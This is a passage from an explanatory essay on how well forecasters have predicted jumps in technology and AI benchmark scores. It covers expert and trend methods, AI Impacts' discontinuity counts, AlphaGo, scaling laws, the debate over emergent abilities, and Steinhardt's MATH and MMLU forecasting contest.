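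The more accurate specialists in that survey were more optimistic about costs and gave wider ranges. Giving wider ranges seems like a sounder lesson than being optimistic, because optimistic forecasts were bound to be more accurate in a period when costs fell unusually fast. Forecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament were too optimistic about progress in climate technology.

Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its final cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, and the forecaster then takes a learning rate from past technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the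 projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The cost histories of these technologies were already known, so the tests are weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance. Still, the method uses experts sensibly, because engineers can inspect a design and don't have to guess how quickly an industry will learn.

Forecasters can also build knowledge of causes into a trend curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, describes a model of airplane performance that included progress in jet engines. Fitted to data from 1960 to 1998, the model predicted later performance better than Moore's law or a standard S-curve. But the reviewers found no method that forecasters generally accept as superior, partly because the best choice depends on the available data and experts.

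### Scoring old forecasts

Researchers have also checked archived technology forecasts to see which methods worked. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at nine attributes of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In this sample, forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the reason was not clear from the data.

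Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, wrote a related report for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than methods based on opinion. This agrees with the energy results, but the comparison is less fair because analysts can extend a trend only where past data exist, while experts are often asked about devices that nobody has built. Trend methods may have scored better partly because they were used on easier questions. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing both methods on the same technologies.

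Hit rates also depend heavily on what counts as a hit. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* used sales as its test, and found that only four of 40 breakthroughs predicted by *MIT Technology Review* (10%) had passed $10 billion. A technology can work well and still sell less than that, so Kahn and Wiener's list might have done much worse under the same rule.

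Coders also have to interpret vague forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), ten senior US Army scientists judged whether old forecasts had come true, mostly by marking them 0 or 1. This kind of scoring gives an almost correct forecast the same mark as a badly wrong one, and it ignores the forecaster's confidence, which a Brier score would take into account.

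### How often does technology jump?

If large breaks are rare, a forecaster who sticks to the trend will seldom be wrong because of one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology and measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years.

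AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be an obvious departure. The counts fall sharply when the standard rises:

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
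| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, since one event can affect several measures. Grace (2020), who summarized the project, counted another five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons caused a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable caused one of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message.

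AI Impacts found that, on average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. Even that overstates how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. Someone who always predicted no such jump at the next data point would have been right almost every time, without any insight into technology.

Some well-known advances were not jumps by this measure. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years or more ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition by a wide margin, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen to represent the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size,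 but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them much harder to find in fast-moving fields. On METR's trend from 2019, time horizons double every 196 days, so ten years of progress would be a 400,000-fold increase. A sudden gain of one or two years would matter a lot to anyone planning around AI, but AI Impacts would not count it. A low rate of jumps worth a century of progress is therefore weak evidence that AI trends will stay smooth.

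Changes in a trend's slope can also matter more than jumps in the long run. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after. More recently, *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test suggesting that the cost of space launches began to fall faster with experience around 2010. Its central forecast therefore assumes that the weight launched will keep growing as it has since then. Under this forecast, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The break helped determine which years to extrapolate from, but only after it had happened.

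### AlphaGo

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess, and for years computers played it poorly. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached nearly the same estimate from the trend in *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that programs had been gaining about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that pace continued.

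In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Coulom's guess and the trend were both about eight years too late. Coulom knew the field as well as anyone, but his guess stayed close to the trend.

Playing strength gives another estimate of the jump. DeepMind let the other leading programs start with four extra stones, and AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone. One stone is worth roughly one amateur rank, so at one rank a year AlphaGo was more than four years ahead, a clear break from the trend. An eight-year lead would still fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires, even though it removed most of the expected wait.

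AI Impacts did not include Go in its case studies, but *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes its view that Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, were a particularly important case to check. The adjustment matters because DeepMind used far more computing power than earlier teams. A curve of playing strength against computing power might show a smaller break than a curve against time, much as Wright's law can follow a change of pace that Moore's law misses. But a forecaster using such a curve in 2014 would have needed to know how much Google was about to spend.

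Better evidence came in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. Lee Sedol studied those games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He may well have judged the October program correctly, but it had improved for another five months by the time they played.

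## Which jumps in AI test scores can scaling trends foresee?

Developers of language models can plot progress against computing power, and a similar plot might have made AlphaGo less surprising. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the performance of a much larger model before paying to train it. The forecast relies on more computing power lowering a model's training error, and on lower training error usually raising its test scores. The first relationship has been much smoother than the second.

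A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave a probability of p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln p, and the average over many tokens is the model's loss. A model that always gave the right token 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A scaling law relates the loss to C, the amount of computing power used in training:

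loss = c + a × C^(−b)

The constant c is the error that remains however large the model becomes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks by a fixed percentage with every tenfold increase in C, about 11% if b is 0.05. Apart from the constant c, this is Wright's law with computing power in place of cumulative production. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have found such curves for loss across more than seven orders of magnitude.

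Averaging probably explains much of this smoothness. The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so sudden progress on one kind of problem hardly changes it. A benchmark has far fewer questions, often all of one kind, and each answer is usually scored as either right or wrong.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring at which predictability disappears. Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the results on each question followed computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer had a correlation with computing power above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities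 so that the listed options added up to 100%, that share fell to 40%. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as the probability of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 6% and the most tempting wrong option 5%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer.

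### When the percentage scale creates the jump

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the usual S-curve of benchmark scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

In this formula, A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If p is the score as a fraction, its logit is ln(p/(1−p)), which equals s × (A − D). When ability grows steadily, the logit therefore rises in a straight line, while the percentage score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

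The table follows an imaginary system that starts at 2% and gains 2 logit units every year.

| Year | Logit | Actual score | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | −1.9 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 53% | 24% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 89% | 35% |

A forecaster who extends the percentages in a straight line is 29 points too low in year 3 and 54 points too low in year 4, and might well conclude that AI progress had suddenly accelerated. Extending the logits in a straight line gives the right answer in both years, because the system improved at a constant rate in logits. The apparent jump comes entirely from reporting the scores as percentages.

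This works well in theory, where the first two scores are exact. On a test with 100 questions, 2% means two correct answers. The same method would forecast 69% for year 3 if the system had happened to get one right, and 35% if it had got four right. Low scores are even less informative on multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing gives 25% on average, and luck typically moves the result on 100 questions by about four points, so a score of 27% may come from guessing alone.

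The forecaster also has to know that the curve is about to become steep. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They mention that Owen raised much the same problem in 2024 work on benchmark predictability, where forecasting was especially hard before scores reached the steep part. The logit scale is therefore most reliable in the middle of a benchmark's life, after scores have clearly begun to rise.

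### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. They listed more than twenty examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computing power, but scores jumped once training took about 2 × 10^22 calculations. Scores for Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many scored well above chance.

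The Word in Context benchmark, one of their examples, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, with about eight times the computing power, and it scored above chance. Neither the flat trend in earlier scores nor the developers' plausible explanation for it had suggested that this would happen.

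Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is correct. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. When p is 50%, the score is 3%. At 80% it is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump. The digits are not actually independent, as the researchers acknowledge, but their results had roughly this shape.

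"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in scores come from strict marking, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on models from the GPT-3 family. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of having to be perfect, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under strict marking. A model that is right once in a thousand times will usually score zero on a hundred questions, so it can easily appear to have no ability.

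They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave full credit for choosing the correct option and none otherwise. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score, which gives partial credit for putting some probability on the correct option. They could also produce sudden gains in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them strictly enough.

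This is good evidence that scores can jump without a jump in the underlying ability, but it is of limited help in forecasting. A company that can see its small models' answers can measure p and work out when p^5 will rise sharply, but an outsider who sees only published scores of zero can't. The strict score is also often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved while the scores of small models stayed close to random. They accepted that strict marking could hide gradual progress, but noted that they could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would rise.

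A later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), questions whether partial credit always removes the jump. It plots scores against loss instead of model size. On MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, accuracy improved only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score showed the same threshold, although both are continuous measures. If different models share the threshold, a scaling law for loss can forecast when the next model will reach it. But researchers can find the threshold only after at least one model has crossed it.

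Chance can also affect whether scores rise smoothly or jump as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting values and the order of the training data. On tasks with longer inputs than those in training, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased, scores therefore rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. A developer that can afford to train its largest model only once gets a result from just one of these groups, so a forecaster could at best give the probability of a jump.

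*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In practice, whether forecasters can foresee a jump depends on the data they have beforehand. Partial-credit scoring, larger tests and repeated training runs make some jumps easier to predict, but developers hold most of this information.

### Putting breaks into the formula

An ordinary scaling law has no place for a break. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that does. With one break it is:

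error = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−k × f)

Here x is whatever the developer increases, such as computing power or the number of training examples. The break comes at x = d, k is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the change is. When x is far below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, which leaves the ordinary scaling law. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−k), so the curve's slope on a log-log plot changes from −c to −(c + k). The forecaster models each additional break by multiplying by another bracket of the same form.

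Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones in tests that held back the largest models or datasets. It gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. In most of these tests, however, the data used for fitting already covered the region around a break.

A sharp break barely affects the data that come before it. The table shows how far the broken curve falls below the old scaling law, using k = 0.4 and ignoring the constant a.

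| Largest x in the data | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of d | 4% | practically nothing |
| Half of d | 15% | 0.004% |
| At d | 24% | 2.7% |
| Twice d | 36% | 24% |

If the break is gradual, a forecaster whose data stop halfway to d may notice that the error is falling faster than before, but if it is sharp, the difference of 0.004% would be lost in the noise. Curves that break slightly later, much later or not at all would then fit the data equally well, so fitting them can't show which is right.

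Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit with four-digit addition. They trained small models on between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaged more than a thousand training runs at each size. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only if the data included results from 720 examples or more. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed data from about 415 examples, roughly where the break is. More training runs would therefore let them forecast the curve from data closer to the break, but not from data well before it. They also conclude that no current method can extrapolate past another sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

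A broken scaling law helps a forecaster recognise a break and adapt to it, but it seldom helps anyone foresee one. Its extra constants can also make forecasts less accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared the one-break formula with a simpler law on twelve benchmarks. Each was more accurate on six, but the average error was 2.5 percentage points for the broken law and 2.0 for the simpler one.

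### How accurate have the forecasts been?

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind before it finished training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth. For the HumanEval forecast, OpenAI assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) would follow a power law, where the pass rate is the proportion of attempts that solve a problem.

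OpenAI recorded the coding forecasts before training ended, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the results. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The report does not give the size of the errors. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable because small models almost never solved them, which left little to extrapolate from. But a sudden gain would be most likely on those problems, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can foresee one.

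The report also describes Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task, so the example shows a weakness of extrapolation rather than an error by OpenAI's forecasters.

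Outsiders had a harder job, because they also had to guess how much computing power OpenAI would use. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews one such attempt, which used estimated computing power to predict loss, then used loss to predict an MMLU score of 79.4%. The actual score was 86.4%, up from a previous record of 75.2%. The forecast was therefore closer than a no-change forecast, but it predicted only about 4 of the 11 points gained. The forecast was based on the assumption that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advance.

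Later tests have used many more models. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They related the score Q, adjusted for guessing, directly to computing power:

−ln Q = A / C^α

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for coding. They fitted A and α for each benchmark and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Their direct method also did better than the usual two-step approach, used in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and elsewhere. That approach first predicts an intermediate measure such as loss and then converts it into a score, so errors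 in the first step carry over into the second.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, results got worse with scale, changed direction, followed no clear trend, varied too much from model to model, or rose suddenly.

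They also found that small changes in the experiment could alter the trend. Two projects that differed in details such as the number of answer options got different trends on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. One project's results rose and fell as models improved, while the other's followed a clean scaling law. On another test, no trend was visible because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster who uses a curve from someone else's experiment may therefore extend a pattern that doesn't exist in the models being forecast.

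These results conflict less than they appear to. Lourie and colleagues asked whether scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted as failures some S-shaped curves that a different formula might have fit. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method largely the same, extended the curve by a factor of less than seven, and fitted it only to models that scored at least five points above chance. This cutoff is a sensible way to get accurate forecasts, but it removes the flat part of the curve, where forecasting is hardest and the disputed jumps begin.

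Forecasters can do somewhat better by not committing to one formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the past scores and token-by-token losses of publicly available models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws, and it also worked on families of models and tasks absent from its training data. The method is still extrapolation, and the network can only learn patterns that earlier models have shown.

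### New training methods and new ways of using a model

Developers fit the constants in a scaling law to models trained and tested in particular ways, so a new method can change those constants in ways that forecasters cannot predict from the existing curve. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 2 logit units to a score, and a new training method adds as much as a tenfold increase would. A model that would have scored 13% now scores 53% with the same computing power. If the benefit stays the same for larger models, the new line of logits runs above the old one and parallel to it, which is a level shift. If the benefit grows with model size, the slope changes as well.

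A new training method can also break the link between loss and test scores. Reasoning models, which learn largely by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, can become much better at mathematics without improving at predicting ordinary text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and compared the ranking with their results on six difficult tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

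Patel and colleagues got a correlation of 0.81 by measuring how well each model predicted the steps of worked solutions to the test problems. In a separate test, similar measures roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's scores later in training, over an 18-fold increase in computing power. So developers can restore the correlation by choosing a measure closer to the task. But finding out which measures worked required models trained by the new methods and those models' scores on some tests.

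Changes in how people use a model can matter as much as changes in training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematics word problems this beat ordinary prompting only for models with about 100 billion parameters or more. In another experiment, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but made a 68-billion-parameter model better at them. Anyone who tested these methods only on small models would have had good reason to abandon them.

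The model size at which a method starts to work can also vary. Other researchers soon found a way to make instruction training work in smaller models of a different design. Training models to write out their working improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as about 40 million parameters. A forecaster who inferred from chain-of-thought prompting that written working helps only very large models would have overestimated the size needed for this task by a factor of more than a thousand.

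Once a new way of using models is known, researchers can often fit a curve to its results. Krajewski and colleagues did this for repeated attempts at programming problems, where a model passes if any of its k attempts is correct. Their formula includes both k and the computing power used in training, and its average error on held-out results was 2.8 percentage points. A forecaster could use it to predict what 100 attempts would achieve after seeing the results of 32 or fewer. Before anyone thought of giving models more than one attempt, k would have been 1 in all the data, and no formula fitted to those data could have shown the effect of increasing k.

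## Who came closest to the jumps in mathematics and knowledge tests between 2021 and 2025?

The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in June 2022, partly because the model was given many attempts at each problem. Forecasters had made public predictions of the best score, so this is one of the few jumps in AI progress that can be checked against forecasts.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

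The four benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, and Something Something v2. The adversarial CIFAR-10 benchmark tests whether image classifiers still recognise small pictures that have been slightly altered to cause mistakes. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can tell what people are doing in short videos.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
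| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. The other two results were within the range the forecasters had considered plausible. Progress on robustness was slower than forecast, so the forecasters did not underestimate progress in every area, and raising all four forecasts would have made the robustness forecast less accurate.

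Steinhardt would have done no better in the first year. He was surprised when the forecasts put MATH accuracy above 50% by 2025. He suspects that most machine learning researchers would have expected even less progress, and recalls someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But this is only his impression, because no researchers had registered forecasts.

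Hypermind's software limited how wide a spread forecasters could enter, which might explain some of the misses. Eli Lifland, a generalist forecaster with a good record, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider spread would have brought the MMLU result within his range. He did not think it would have done the same for his MATH forecast, which was even further from the result than the Hypermind average. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, Sempere's team, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the spread. The team gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years of progress.

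The size of the MATH error was also partly due to timing. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Google's record score in *Minerva* on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the no-change forecast would have been exactly right, and Hypermind's 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high. The MMLU miss is better evidence that the forecasters expected too little progress, because DeepMind's model Chinchilla had set the MMLU record three months before the deadline.

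### Could a trend have predicted Minerva?

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the MATH benchmark, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The forecasters had only these scores, all from the same paper, so they had no trend over time to extend.

OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a score of 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10^35 parameters and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. Extrapolating from the same two scores on the logit scale gives about 10^19 parameters, still some 20 million times the size of the largest model that Google used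 in 2022. The trend was also unreliable, since a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored only 5.2% when it had a few worked examples but no extra training.

Google built Minerva on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters. Extending the line through the GPT-2 scores to that size gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 models had special training in mathematics and PaLM did not. But it suggests that the trend roughly captured the effect of size, and that the jump came from changes other than size.

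Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues describe two such changes in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They first trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas, which earlier methods of collecting web text had often removed. They then had the model write many solutions to each problem (64 for the largest version) and took the most common final answer. The table shows the MATH score after each step.

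| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Majority voting works because a problem usually has many more wrong answers than right ones, so the wrong votes are split. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 34% of its attempts and its most common wrong answer in 10%. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will almost always get the most votes, even though most attempts are wrong. Voting can therefore raise the model's score by 17 points without further training.

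The two steps together raised the logit by 2.35 without changing the model's size. On the GPT-2 trend, that gain would have required roughly ten successive tenfold increases in size. Even the smallest Minerva model, with voting, scored twice Hypermind's forecast.

A forecaster in 2021 could have seen one of the main causes of the jump in mathematics scores but would have had to guess at the others. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that extra training on mathematics let a small model match one 130 times larger, so someone reading their paper closely might have guessed that more such training would help a great deal. But they also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering, as Minerva does on every problem. The research on chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting that Minerva built on appeared in 2022, after the first round of forecasts had closed.

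Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's latest public language model, which scored 19.1%. The best available system had therefore already passed 12.7% without Google's special training, but nobody had published the score. When few teams work on a benchmark, published scores can lag behind what models can do and then catch up in one step.

Forecasters who have no trend to extrapolate can still look at how scores changed on similar benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, almost exactly as MATH scores did. LAMBADA is only one example, and somebody picked it after seeing the Minerva result, so it doesn't show that 50% was the right central forecast. But it suggests that forecasts for a new benchmark with a low score should have a much wider spread than Hypermind's forecasters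 gave.

MMLU had a little more history, but not enough for a reliable extrapolation. The series in Steinhardt (2022), *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, begins with 43.9% in July 2020 and 48.9% in October 2020. Extending the line through those scores gives 90% for June 2022, which is 22 points too high, while Hypermind's forecast was 10 points too low. Judgment was more accurate than extrapolation here, mostly because two scores less than three months apart are a poor basis for predicting the next 20 months.

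### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and published his reasoning. The exercise is unusually helpful because he worked out what several methods would predict before combining them.

Steinhardt estimated that MATH scores had been rising by roughly 2.9 points a month, which would put them at 85.1% a year later. The exact pace was nearer 2.7 points, which gives 83%. He thought both projections were too high, because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a sudden early gain. He guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace and reach 71%.

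Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would publish anything relevant. Six leading language-model papers had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For major papers on mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. He thought these two outcomes tended to go together, and that a new language model might not be tested on MATH, so he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

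His third method, adding up possible improvements to Minerva, gave a median gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried, which again meant a score of 71%. He raised his final median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. The actual score was 69.6%, which OpenAI researchers achieved with a version of GPT-4.

Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Steinhardt noticed that Minerva did much better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of 57, with 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that combined their strengths would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. He added a year of progress at three quarters of the past pace to get 85%, but his median forecast was 82%, to allow for less optimistic possibilities. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

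The table compares these forecasts with two simple rules. The straight lines run through the first and latest scores in each series, excluding MMLU results from models with extra training.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | −19 | 67.5% | −19 |
| Straight line | 83% | +14 | 85% | −1 |
| Steinhardt's slowed trend | 71% | +1 | 85% | −1 |
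| Steinhardt's final median | 73% | +3 | 82% | −4 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | +4 | about 82% | about −4 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | −6 | 72.5% | −14 |
| Actual score | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The straight line did well on MMLU, where it drew on several scores over 20 months. It did badly on MATH because it extended Minerva's one-time gain as if it were a steady pace. Steinhardt's judgment was most valuable on MATH, since he recognised that much of the gain was a one-time jump and used other benchmarks to estimate what would follow. His slowed trends were closer to the results than his final forecasts on both tests. Some of this was luck, since the slowed trend for MATH would have given 64% if he had guessed 40% of the earlier pace, and 78% if he had guessed 80%.

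On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was also closer than the 79.4% that one outsider derived for GPT-4 from a scaling law. Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% is harder to defend because, as Steinhardt pointed out at the time, it was below the score that combining two existing models would have given.

Steinhardt (2023) reviewed both his reasoning and his results in *AI forecasting two years in*. The table compares his guesses about the sources of progress on MATH with his later estimates, which are rough because OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4.

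| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 (points) | Estimate in August 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many answers | 8, perhaps 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step working | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

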